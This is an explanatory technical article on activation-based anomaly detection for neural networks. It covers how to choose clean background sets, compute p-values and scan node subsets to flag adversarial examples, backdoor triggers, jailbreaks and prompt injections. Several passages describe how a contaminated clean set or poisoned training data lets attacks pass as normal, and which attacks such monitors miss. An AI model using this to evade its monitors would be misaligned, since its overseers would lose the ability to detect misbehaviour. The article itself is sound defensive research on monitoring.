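# Detecting anomalous neural network activations by comparison with clean inputs

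## What the method tests and what it needs

Anomaly detection on neural network activations is a family of methods that use a network's internal workings to detect inputs that differ from those it normally handles. A neural network consists of layers of small units called *nodes*. Each node combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a number, which is its *activation* for a given input. Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer outputs 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a single token yields about 131,000 activations. Most users look only at the network's final answer, which can seem ordinary even when the activations behind it are not.

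The detector needs a *background set* of M inputs that its builder has good reason to think are clean. The network processes each of them once, and the detector stores the activations. It then compares the activations of a new input, the *evaluation input*, with the stored ones, node by node. This tests whether the new input could have come from the same source as the clean ones, not whether it is dangerous. If the background set consists of English emails, the detector may flag a harmless recipe in Finnish and miss an attack written in plain business English.

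### Four statistical terms

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the evaluation input comes from the same source as the background set. If a new input comes from the same source as 99 clean ones, its activation at any given node is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 5 in 100 chance of being one of the five largest. In a layer of 1,000 nodes, this should happen at about 50. If it happens at 120, the null hypothesis looks doubtful, but it is harder to tell how doubtful because nodes tend to move together. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, point out that the expected count is the same whether or not the individual results are independent. However, the usual formula for how far the count strays from 50 by chance assumes independence.

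A *p-value* measures how unusual a new input's activation is at one node. It is the share of clean activations at least as extreme as the new one, with one added to the top and bottom of the fraction so that it never reaches zero. If 2 of the 99 clean inputs produced an activation at least as high as the new input's, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. This means that a clean input would produce an activation this extreme at this node about 3 times in 100, not that the new input has a 97% probability of being anomalous.

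The *false positive rate* is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm. If a detector flags 50 of 1,000 clean inputs that its builder kept out of the background set, the rate is 5%. At that rate, a service that handles a million clean prompts a day would get 50,000 false alarms.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two anomalous inputs score 9 and 5, and three clean ones score 6, 3 and 2. The anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score clean inputs higher than anomalous ones. AUROC does not take into account where the alarm threshold is set, although that choice matters a good deal.

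### The inputs it is meant to catch

Some of the targets are attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give standard definitions of these in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US standards agency NIST. An adversarial example is an input modified to make a deployed model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave. A triggered backdoor is an input containing a pattern, such as a small square of white pixels, that sets off behaviour an attacker planted in the model during training. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs. A prompt injection places instructions in untrusted text, such as an incoming email, that an application pastes into the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

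Other targets need not involve an attack on the network. Generated content is an image, text or recording produced by another network, and *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) applies the method to generated images. Unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", inputs are data collected at a different time or under different conditions from the training data.

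Using one detector for different kinds of anomaly depends on an assumption that *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020) makes explicit: when an anomaly is present, at least some subset of the activations will look systematically extreme. Because the assumption doesn't specify which subset, the same procedure can work for a doctored sound file and a backdoored image. But the assumption can be false, and the detector will miss an attack that leaves every group of nodes within its usual range.

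### Compared with a classifier trained on attacks

The more common way to build a monitor is supervised learning, which trains a classifier to separate labeled examples of attacks from labeled examples of ordinary inputs. Researchers call the classifier a probe when it reads a network's activations. Comparison with clean inputs requires no examples of attacks, which is attractive because nobody has examples of future attacks.

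In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts to measure how much worse linear probes perform on datasets they weren't trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from datasets in its training data, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each test dataset entirely. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This is partly because a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and if a dataset contains only attacks, a probe can label its prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset.

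However, supervised methods are becoming less dependent on plentiful or well-matched examples. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) append a short instruction to classify the user's message and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised average AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points, and meaningless class labels ("A" and "B") worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Adding many negatives (1,750 ordinary emails in the spam task) gave an AUROC about 0.05 higher on average than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Supervised methods may therefore need very few attack examples. But Tyagi and Heimersheim tested on spam and dishonest answers, which people had already recognised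 and collected, and they warn that success on these tasks does not guarantee success on novel misbehaviour.

Detectors trained without attack examples can perform worse than those trained with them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors fitted only to safe data with a linear probe also trained on unsafe examples, using six language models. These detectors do not scan subsets of nodes, but they also model what is normal. On the five larger models, the best of them trailed the probe by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade when the labelled examples are unlikely to cover the unsafe inputs that will occur.

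The AUROC figures make the safe-data detectors look better than they would be as alarms, though. With the false positive rate held at 5%, the probe caught between 90% and 96% of unsafe cases on those five models, while the best safe-data detector for each model caught between 46% and 73%. This comparison matters most for running an alarm. The probe was tested under favorable conditions, because its training labels suited the test, and Fomin's results suggest that conditions will often be less favorable in deployment.

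A second drawback follows from the null hypothesis. A test of whether an input comes from the same source as the clean inputs will correctly reject harmless inputs from a new source. When Chen and colleagues added harmless data from two domains absent from their safe set, the AUROC of one of their detectors ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning that the detector tended to rate harmless inputs as more anomalous than harmful ones. A correction fitted to 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model. This is a large improvement from so little data, but fitting the correction requires attack examples.

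The method always has two requirements, and the first is access to activations. Whoever runs the model has this access, but a customer who only exchanges text with a company's server does not. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) excludes the customer's situation. Its monitor needs 200 clean examples for calibration, but no knowledge of the attack and no change to the model's weights.

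The second requirement is the clean set itself. McFowland and colleagues assume that it contains no anomalous patterns. This matters because attacks in the clean set make later attacks of the same kind look normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a related line of research, also depends on clean data, which it calls "trusted" data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an online setting, where the detector learns only from trusted data, from an offline setting, where it also learns from the unlabelled test data. A monitor that must judge each input as it arrives is in the online setting.

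### From disease maps to network layers

Subset scanning, the best-developed version of the method, began as a way of finding clusters on maps. Costa and Kulldorff trace the theory of spatial scan statistics to a 1965 paper by Joseph Naus on the clustering of random points in two dimensions. The method is to move a window across a map, count the points inside it at each position, and test whether the highest count is larger than chance would explain. Martin Kulldorff turned this into a widely used public health tool, SaTScan, and wrote the first versions of the software at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI). According to NCI's *SaTScan™* page, one purpose of the software is to check whether reported disease clusters are statistically significant.

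Scanning with circular windows can miss outbreaks of other shapes. *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three local hospitals, which may be too small to notice at any one hospital and may also disappear in the citywide total. Ideally, one would check every possible group of hospitals, but N locations form 2^N groups, or about 10^30 for 100 locations. Neill proved that for many common scoring functions, sorting the locations by a suitable priority and checking only N groups is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring group. In Neill's tests, scans that used this shortcut on groups of nearby locations detected outbreaks two days sooner than existing methods.

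McFowland and colleagues then extended the search from maps to general tables of records and attributes. Their Fast Generalized Subset Scan converts each entry in the table into a p-value and looks for a group of records and a group of attributes that together have too many low p-values. In one of their examples, smugglers hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs, so several shipments from the same country are each slightly heavier than they should be. The shipments are unusual enough to inspect only when considered as a group.

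The method extends easily to neural networks, with inputs in place of records and nodes in place of attributes. Skyler Speakman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, extended it this way with other colleagues in *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations* (2018). Their version is simpler because it ranks the activations directly, whereas the 2013 method had to fit a probability model to the clean data and rank the resulting likelihoods. In *Deep Mining* (2020), Speakman, Cintas and colleagues searched for groups of altered images that are "weird together", as the smuggler's containers are.

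### The procedure in outline

Subset scanning of activations takes five steps. Distance-based detectors, such as the one Min and colleagues built, follow the same outline but use the activations' distance from their average on clean inputs instead of p-values.

1. Collect clean inputs from the source the network is expected to serve. Most form the background set, and the rest stay aside as a held-out clean set.
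2. Record the activation of every node in the chosen layer for each background input.
3. Rank each activation of a new input against the M stored activations at the same node, and turn the rank into a p-value.
4. Combine the p-values by searching for the subset of nodes with the most surprising excess of low ones. The score of that subset, its scan statistic, becomes the score of the input.
5. Threshold the score. The held-out clean inputs go through the same ranking and search, and the builder sets the alarm at a level that only a tolerable share of them exceed.

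## Choosing the clean background set

The p-value at each node is a rank among the background activations, so a poorly chosen background set distorts every later step. The background inputs should come from the same source as the clean inputs the network will process in use, contain none of the kind of anomaly the detector should catch, and be *exchangeable* with new clean inputs. Exchangeable means that shuffling the order of the inputs doesn't change the joint probability of their activations. A new clean input is then equally likely to take any rank, which is the only property the p-values require. Drawing the background inputs and the new input at random from the same pool is enough to make them exchangeable.

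What counts as clean depends on what the detector is meant to find. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* uses images known to be real as the background for detecting generated ones. In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) used true statements about cities as the background for detecting false ones. Their test for stereotypes used sentences labelled "unrelated" as the background and stereotypical sentences as the anomalies. This background may be a poor choice, because stereotypical sentences also differ from unrelated ones in fitting their context. The detector may be responding to that fit, in which case an ordinary, relevant sentence could also set it off.

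### Why training inputs are a risky choice

The inputs that trained the network are often the largest clean collection available. But training adjusts the weights to suit those inputs, so the network may respond to them differently from new inputs of the same kind. A new clean input could then look anomalous only because the network had never seen it. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, give this effect of training as the reason training images and new images are not exchangeable.

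They also checked how much this matters for image classifiers. With training images as the only reference, the p-values of new clean images were mostly uniform or somewhat too large, which reduces detections but doesn't add false alarms. The exception was the ResNet-34 network, where p-values away from the extremes were too small. When held-out images were the reference for the final score, the p-values were uniform. Detection hardly changed. At a 5% false positive rate, both versions caught about 98% of images from foreign datasets, averaged over the same 12 combinations of network and data. So in these tests, using training images removed the detector's guarantee about false alarms but barely reduced its power.

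When clean inputs are scarce, Haroush and colleagues' compromise is to use training images to rank activations inside the network and reserve held-out images to convert the final score into a p-value. The guarantee covers the final score, but p-values at individual nodes may still be inaccurate.

A milder version of the problem can arise when a detector scores inputs that helped to fit it. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10% and got averages between 12.5% and 15.7% in backdoor tests on four language models. Of the 56 individual rates, 53 were above 10%. The researchers attribute the excess to random variation in a calibration set of only 200 examples, but random variation should produce rates both above and below 10%, unless the tests all shared one unlucky sample. Another possible cause is that their leave-one-out procedure refits only the last stage of the detector.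 The mean and spread of each activation still come from all 200 examples, including the one being tested, so calibration examples will look slightly more normal than new ones.

### How many inputs the set needs

An activation higher than all M background activations gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(M + 1). Published studies differ widely in M. Min and colleagues used 200 examples, though their detector measures distances, so this minimum does not apply to it. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* used 800 recordings for one speech recogniser and 300 for another. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* used 7,000 of 10,000 validation images only as background. Other studies have used up to 9,000 examples.

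| M | Smallest p-value | ln(1/p) | Nodes out of 4,096 where a clean input should reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0050 | 5.3 | 20 |
| 800 | 0.0012 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 7,000 | 0.00014 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| 9,000 | 0.00011 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

The last column shows why a small background set makes attacks harder to detect. Suppose an attack pushes ten nodes far beyond anything in the background. With M = 200, a clean input exceeds the whole background at about 20 nodes by chance, so ten more are easy to overlook. With M = 9,000, this happens at one node or none, so ten would stand out. A small set also gives no way to distinguish an activation just above the previous maximum from one a hundred times higher.

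Small sets also make the cut-off imprecise. With 200 inputs, a cut-off meant to flag 5% of clean activations may flag about 2% to 8%, depending on which inputs the builder drew. With 9,000, the range is roughly 4.5% to 5.5%. The error doesn't average out in use, because every later input is compared with the same background set. Haroush and colleagues note that the usual guarantee about false alarms holds on average over possible reference sets, but not necessarily for any particular one.

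The floor on p-values matters most when an alarm depends on a single p-value. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested detectors that give each input one score and rank it against clean scores. One of their reference sets contained only the clean examples from a random sample of 50. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector using that set never caught anything, because its smallest possible p-value was about 2%. Subset scanning should suffer less because it combines evidence from many nodes, and an unexpected cluster of p-values at 0.005 can still be convincing. A few hundred inputs may therefore be enough to detect an anomaly that disturbs much of a layer, but one confined to a few nodes probably requires thousands.

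### Anomalies in the background set

If an anomalous input activates a node more strongly than all M = 1,000 clean background inputs, its p-value at that node is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. But if 20 of the background inputs contain the same anomaly, and 10 of those activate the node more strongly than the new input does, the p-value rises to (10 + 1)/1,001, or about 0.011. The node's evidence, measured as ln(1/p), then falls from 6.9 to 4.5, and the same loss occurs at every node that the anomaly affects in this way.

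Collecting more inputs from the same source doesn't fix contamination in the background set. If 2% of 100,000 background inputs are contaminated, and half of those have higher anomaly scores than the input being tested, the p-value is still about 0.01. A clean set of that size would have given 0.00001.

Contamination mostly causes missed attacks and seldom causes false alarms. Bashari and colleagues prove a bound for a reference set with n₀ clean inputs and n₁ anomalies. If the detector raises an alarm whenever p ≤ α, its false positive rate is at most

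α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those anomalies that score no higher than the alarm cut-off. Take α = 5%, with 980 clean inputs and 20 anomalies. If all 20 score above the cut-off, F is 0 and the false positive rate is at most 3.1%. If all 20 score below it, F is 1 and the rate can rise only to 5.1%. The first case is the usual one, because a working detector gives anomalies high scores. The detector then raises fewer alarms of every sort, including the ones its builder wants. The effect is worst when α is smaller than the contaminated share. At α = 1%, an input would have to outscore at least 11 of the 20 anomalies to raise an alarm at all.

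Bashari and colleagues' experiments on images agree with this. The clean images came from CIFAR-10 and the anomalies from six other datasets. They contaminated both the reference set and the detector's training data, and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. Each cell below gives the results for 1%, 3% and 5% contamination.

| Treatment of the reference set | False positive rate | Detections relative to no treatment |
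|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remove the highest scores without looking | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label the 50 highest scores, remove only real anomalies | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Remove every anomaly (requires full labels) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Removing suspicious inputs without inspecting them seems to detect the most anomalies, but only because it exceeds the target false positive rate. It also discards unusual clean inputs, which narrows the range of activations treated as normal. Labelling 50 inputs recovers most of the detection lost to contamination and keeps the false positive rate at or below the target.

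Labelling works only if someone can recognise the anomaly. An image from the wrong dataset is easy to spot, but Cintas and colleagues describe adversarial changes to images as too small for a person to see, and the audio attacks leave recordings up to 99.9% similar to the originals. For these attacks, relying on where the inputs came from is safer, for example by collecting them somewhere an attacker could not have altered them. The experiments also don't show how badly contamination affects a scan over many nodes. Rateike and colleagues assume a clean reference set and leave small amounts of contamination to future work.

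If the background set is contaminated, the builder can remove the bad inputs and rank again without changing the network. Contaminated training data, however, alters the network's weights and therefore its activations, which no choice of background can undo. Cintas and colleagues tested this second problem separately by training autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on data that included attacked images.

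A clean background can still work on a compromised network, because a planted backdoor should stay inactive on clean inputs. Backdoor detection depends on this, but it fails if the model already misbehaves on clean prompts. If the builder takes the background from the poisoned training data, the background is compromised too, because the attacker's trigger examples then count as normal. This is another reason to avoid training inputs.

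### One background set or one per class

A detector for an image classifier can compare each image with clean images of only the class that the network predicts, which makes anomalous activations easier to detect. For example, suppose a classifier for ten kinds of clothing has a node that responds strongly to shoes, and an attacker alters a photo of a shoe so that the network calls it a shirt, but the node still responds strongly. In a background of all ten classes, about a tenth of the images also activate the node strongly, so the p-value may be an unremarkable 0.05. In a background of only shirts, the altered photo may activate the node more strongly than any of the clean images.

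Splitting the background by class leaves fewer inputs for each comparison. With 7,000 images split equally among ten classes, each class has 700, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.00014 to 0.0014. Haroush and colleagues checked their p-values on ten-class datasets, using 800 held-out images per class for the reference and 200 for the check. They left out CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because it had too few images.

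The network may also misclassify a clean image, and the detector then compares it with the background for the wrong class. Haroush and colleagues show that the false positive rate is at most α times the share of correct predictions, plus the share of wrong ones. For a classifier that is right 92% of the time and an α of 5%, this limit is 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.08, or 12.6%. In this worst case, every misclassified image raises an alarm. Some builders may not mind these alarms, since a warning about a wrong prediction is useful.

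The alternative is to compare the image with every class and keep the largest p-value, so that the detector raises an alarm only if the image looks anomalous for all of them. This keeps the false positive rate at or below α however often the classifier is wrong. But it could easily miss the altered shoe, because most of the network's activations may still resemble those for a normal shoe. Comparing with the predicted class therefore seems better for detecting adversarial examples, and comparing with every class seems better for detecting inputs that belong to no class.

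Most uses of a language model involve no predicted class. Haroush and colleagues suggest clustering the inputs instead, but leave this to future work. A simpler option is to keep a separate background set for each application that uses the model.

### When the background doesn't match the inputs in use

Small differences between the background set and ordinary use can add up to a false alarm, because subset scanning searches for groups of nodes with more low p-values than expected. Suppose activations at each node follow a bell curve, and a harmless change of topic raises them by half a standard deviation at 300 of a layer's 1,000 nodes. The chance of a p-value below 0.05 at each of those 300 nodes rises from 5% to about 13%, which is too small a change to notice at a single node. Over the whole layer, however, the expected number of low p-values rises from 50 to 73.

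Min and colleagues report that a calibration set of general instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code. For those two uses, they calibrated on examples from the same benchmark as the test inputs. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with harmless data from new domains.

A background with the right topics in the right proportions can still lead to more false alarms for some users than for others. For example, 90% of prompts might be emails and 10% code, both in the background and in use. At a node that responds strongly only to code, every code prompt then gets a p-value of about 0.1 or less, because only other code prompts activate the node about as strongly. If many nodes behave like this, code prompts will score high as a group. The detector could flag half of the code prompts and none of the emails, and its overall false positive rate would still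 be 5%. A separate background for code would fix this, if there are enough code prompts to fill one.

Length and format need the same care. Recordings of different lengths produce different numbers of activations, so the audio study cut every recording to the length of the shortest clip in the background, clean and attacked sets. In deployment, the length of the shortest future clip is unknown, so the builder must choose a length in advance and decide how to handle shorter clips. Prompt injections usually make a prompt longer, so a detector could appear to work when it is only reacting to length. Min and colleagues checked for this and found that larger increases in length were not associated with larger increases in score.

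Mismatch can distort an evaluation too. In the audio study's experiment on the Common Voice dataset, the background and clean test recordings came from the training split, while the attacked recordings came from the test split. Some of the measured separation could therefore reflect the difference between splits rather than the attack. In one of the experiments on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the background included the unaltered originals of the attacked clips. This probably made the attacks look more normal and harder to detect, if it had any effect. A fair test takes the clean and attacked inputs from the same pool and keeps both out of the background.

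### Checking the set and refreshing it

Running held-out clean inputs through the network and computing their p-values at each node tests whether the background set is suitable. If it is, the p-values should be uniformly distributed, so of 200 held-out inputs, about 10 should have a p-value of 0.05 or less at any given node, and about 100 should have one of 0.5 or less. Rateike and colleagues plotted these distributions for all 4,096 nodes in one layer of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. The distributions were roughly flat for true statements and far from flat for false ones. Haroush and colleagues instead plotted sorted p-values against the values expected from a uniform distribution. In their plot, a curve below the diagonal means the p-values are too small.

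Counts of 6 or 15 where 10 is expected mean little, and a few of the 4,096 nodes will reach 20 by chance. Nodes that often output exactly zero will also have uneven p-values, because ties push many of them up to 1. Patterns across many nodes are more informative. Too many low p-values at a large share of nodes suggest that the new inputs activate those nodes more strongly than the background did. Too many p-values at both ends suggest that the background is too narrow, and too many in the middle suggest that it is more varied than the new inputs.

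The held-out inputs should be recent ones from actual use. If they are left over from the original collection, the check will pass even when that collection looks nothing like the inputs in deployment. The builder should also repeat the check for each main topic, format and range of lengths, because in the example of emails and code, the pooled result would look fine. The check can't detect contamination. If 2% of the background and 2% of the held-out inputs carry the same attack, the two sets are still exchangeable and the p-values are still uniform. Uniform p-values at each node also don't show how often a clean input will have many low p-values at once, so the builder needs a separate set of clean inputs to set the alarm threshold.

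The background set needs to be replaced whenever the network's weights change, because the stored activations came from the old weights. It also needs to be replaced when the input's context or preprocessing changes, such as the developer's instructions to a language model or the way an application resizes images. Otherwise, it needs to be replaced when recent clean inputs fail the uniformity check. None of the studies described here measured how quickly a background set becomes outdated, so a fixed schedule would be a guess.

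It is better to refresh the background set by sampling recent inputs at random, whether or not they raised an alarm, then examining the highest-scoring ones and removing only the attacks. Adding only inputs that raised no alarm causes two problems. Attacks that the detector missed enter the background and make later attacks harder to catch. Clean inputs that it wrongly flagged stay out, so the background gets narrower with each refresh and false alarms increase, much as they did when Bashari and colleagues removed the highest-scoring inputs without examining them.

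## Turning each activation into a p-value

The detector ranks a new input against the background set one node at a time. If the new input's activation at a node is a, its *empirical p-value* there is

p = (1 + number of background activations ≥ a) / (M + 1).

A layer of 4,096 nodes gives 4,096 p-values. The conversion puts all the nodes on one scale, even if one node's activations run from 0 to 0.1 and another's from −50 to 50. It also requires no assumption about the shape of the activations' distribution, because it uses only their order. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, includes a subset scanning detector that takes a classifier, background data and a choice of layer.

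### Why the formula adds one

The p-value of a new activation can be calculated as (b + 1)/(M + 1), where b is the number of the M background activations that are at least as high. Using b/M instead makes low p-values too common. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows this for tests that compare a result with random simulations, and the same argument applies to background inputs. For a clean input, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to M. With M = 200, b/M is 0.05 or less when b is between 0 and 10, which is 11 of the 201 possibilities, or 5.5%. With (b + 1)/(M + 1), b must be between 0 and 9, which is just under 5% of the possibilities.

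The correction adds one to include the new activation in the ranking. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) describes this as treating the observed value as one more exchangeable draw. The count can't be zero because the new activation is always at least as high as itself.

Leaving out the correction causes a small error at one node but a serious one across many. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, each tested against 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no adjustment for the number of tests can remove them. In a layer of 4,096 nodes with M = 1,000, a clean input would get a p-value of zero at about four nodes, where the evidence, ln(1/p), would be infinite.

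### Ties and p-value ranges

When the new activation equals some of the background activations, the formula counts these ties as higher, which raises the p-value. McFowland and colleagues replaced the single p-value with a range. If G background activations are higher than the new one and T are equal to it, the range runs from G/(M + 1) to the ordinary p-value, (G + T + 1)/(M + 1).

Speakman and colleagues (2018) work through an example with background activations of −1, −1, 0.2 and 0.75. The last column below gives the share of each range that lies below a significance level α of 0.5.

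| New activation | Higher (G) | Equal (T) | Range | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 2/5 to 3/5 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2/5 to 1 | 1/6 |

The detector adds up these shares instead of classifying each p-value as low or not low. If the three activations came from three nodes with this background, the total would be about 1.67 low p-values, compared with an expected 1.5. Counting only the upper ends would give 1.

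For clean inputs, the average share of the p-value range below α equals α, however many ties there are. McFowland and colleagues illustrate this with an attribute that has the same value in every record. Its ordinary p-value is always 1, while its p-value range runs from 0 to 1, which correctly reflects that the attribute is uninformative.

### Nodes that often output zero

Many networks pass each node's output through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a node may output exactly zero for most inputs. In a right-tailed test, *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* gives any activation tied with the smallest background value a p-value of 1, so every zero at such a node gets a p-value of 1.

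Suppose each of 1,000 nodes is active for 2% of clean inputs and outputs zero otherwise. At α = 0.05, the detector's expected count of low p-values is 50, but a clean input produces only about 20. An attack that activates 40 of these nodes produces about twice as many low p-values as a clean input, but still fewer than 50. Trying several values of α helps, because 40 is well above the 20 expected at α = 0.02. But nodes in a real layer differ in how often they are active, so no single α suits them all.

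Using p-value ranges corrects the count. A zero at one of these nodes has a range from about 0.02 to 1, and about 3% of that range lies below 0.05. The inactive nodes therefore add about 30 to the count for a clean input, which brings it to the expected 50. The attack raises the count to about 69.

Published detectors handle ties differently. Cintas and colleagues kept only the upper end of each p-value range, although their autoencoders used ReLU. This is simple and gives the same result every time, but it can hide an excess of active nodes. Rateike and colleagues drew one p-value at random from each range. Their p-values are uniform for clean inputs, but the same input can get a different score each time, and the scan may pick out inactive nodes that happened to get low p-values. Adding up shares avoids the randomness, so it seems the better default for ReLU layers.

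A builder can also record each node's value before the ReLU, where exact ties are rare. But the later layers receive 0 for both −1 and −5, so an anomaly among negative values can't affect the network's answer. Ties can also come from rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, has only 128 different values between 1 and 2.

### High, low or merely rare

The formula at the start of this section is *right-tailed*, meaning it gives low p-values only to unusually high activations. A *left-tailed* p-value counts background activations at or below the new one, so it can detect nodes that an anomaly suppresses. A *two-sided* p-value is twice the smaller of these two, up to a maximum of 1. It can detect both unusually high and unusually low activations, but an activation above the whole background gets 2/(M + 1) instead of 1/(M + 1).

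Unlike any of these, a *density-based* p-value can detect a value that is rare without being extreme. The detector uses the background to estimate how common values near each activation are, then ranks the new activation by that density instead of by its size. McFowland and colleagues' original method for tables works this way.

For example, suppose a node outputs between 0 and 2 for 500 clean inputs and between 8 and 10 for another 499. This could happen if the node distinguishes emails from code.

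| p-value | New activation −3 | New activation 5 | New activation 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-tailed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Left-tailed | 0.001 | 0.501 | 1 |
| Two-sided | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Density-based | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only the density-based p-value flags the 5, which falls between the two peaks. Cintas and colleagues report that activations in some layers have two peaks. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) detects unfamiliar images in a similar way, by scoring each node's state by how well clean data cover it. However, a value between the peaks may come from a harmless input, such as an email with some code in it. The builder must also choose how much to smooth the density estimate, and with a small background set, values in the ordinary gaps between activations can look rare. The background activations also shape the estimate, so they look slightly more common than new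 clean ones unless the builder estimates the density from separate inputs.

Rateike and colleagues compared tails on OPT-6.7B. They scanned 800 sentences at a time, 10% of them anomalous. In the table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that were anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous sentences that the scan flagged. Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of about 0.10.

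| Scan | False statements about cities: precision, recall | Toxic text: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left-tailed | 0.21, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.38 |
| Right-tailed | 0.46, 0.33 | 0.16, 0.39 |
| Everything flagged by either one | 0.19, 0.46 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| Two-sided | 0.81, 0.27 | 0.14, 0.37 |

The two-sided scan looks best on city statements, but precision on those statements had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across ten test sets for the first, second and fourth scans. The paper also gives a precision of 0.69, not 0.19, for what appears to be the same combined scan. The toxic text results are steadier. Combining the left and right scans found about 10 percentage points more of the toxic sentences, with almost no loss of precision. On stereotypes, every version was close to random.

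There is better evidence that anomalies move different nodes in different directions. When half the sentences were false or toxic, the left-tailed and right-tailed scans found entirely separate sets of nodes. So someone building a detector without knowing which direction to expect should probably test both. After a ReLU, though, the left tail is only useful at nodes that are nearly always active. If a node outputs zero for 70% of clean inputs, a zero at that node can't have a left-tailed p-value below about 0.7.

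### Storing histograms instead of activations

Ranking requires the detector to keep every background activation. With 9,000 inputs and 4,096 nodes at 4 bytes per number, this takes about 147 MB per layer, or 4.7 GB for 32 layers. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) replaces the activations at each node with a histogram, which stores only the edges of a few bins and the number of activations in each. If more than 10% of the activations share one value, such as zero, that value gets its own bin.

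The p-value range follows from the bin counts. Activations in higher bins are certainly higher than the new one. Those in the same bin could be higher or lower, so the detector treats them as ties. If the new activation falls in bin k, and bin i contains Cᵢ background activations, then

lowest p = (sum of Cᵢ over bins above k) / (M + 1)

highest p = (sum of Cᵢ over bins above k, plus Cₖ, plus 1) / (M + 1).

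Suppose 99 background activations fall into four bins, from low to high, with counts of 50, 30, 15 and 4. A new activation in the third bin has a p-value range of 4/100 to (4 + 15 + 1)/100, or 0.04 to 0.20.

The paper's equations give a minimum of 0.95 and a maximum of 0.81 for the same case. They seem to count the activations below the new one, whereas the text describes counting those at or above it. Numbering the bins from high to low would correct the direction of the count, but the minimum would still exceed the maximum. Anyone implementing the method should use the version derived here.

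Akumu and colleagues measured resource use on ArtGAN, a network that generates paintings, and used 500 background inputs for the memory tests. They also tested kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each background activation and adds the bumps together to form a smooth curve. They computed the p-value as the area under this curve to the right of the new activation, so the test is still right-tailed and would miss a value between two peaks.

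| | Raw activations | Histograms | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 1,000 nodes | 669 MB | 484 MB | 705 MB |
| Memory, 32,768 nodes | 834 MB | 570 MB | 1,400 MB |
| Preparation, 32,768 nodes | none | 34 seconds | 2,371 seconds |
| Computing p-values, full background | 0.033 seconds | 0.009 seconds | 44 seconds |

The memory saving of about 30% that the researchers report doesn't measure how well histograms compress the activations. At 1,000 nodes, the activations of 500 inputs take up only about 4 MB, so most of the 185 MB difference must come from something else in the programs. From 1,000 to 32,768 nodes, memory use grows by 165 MB with raw activations and 86 MB with histograms, which is a better indication of the compression. The saving should be much larger with thousands of background inputs, because a histogram with a fixed number of bins stays the same size as inputs are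 added.

Histograms worked about as well as raw activations for detecting creative images, invalid molecules and adversarial images of digits. The researchers didn't report detection results for kernel density estimation.

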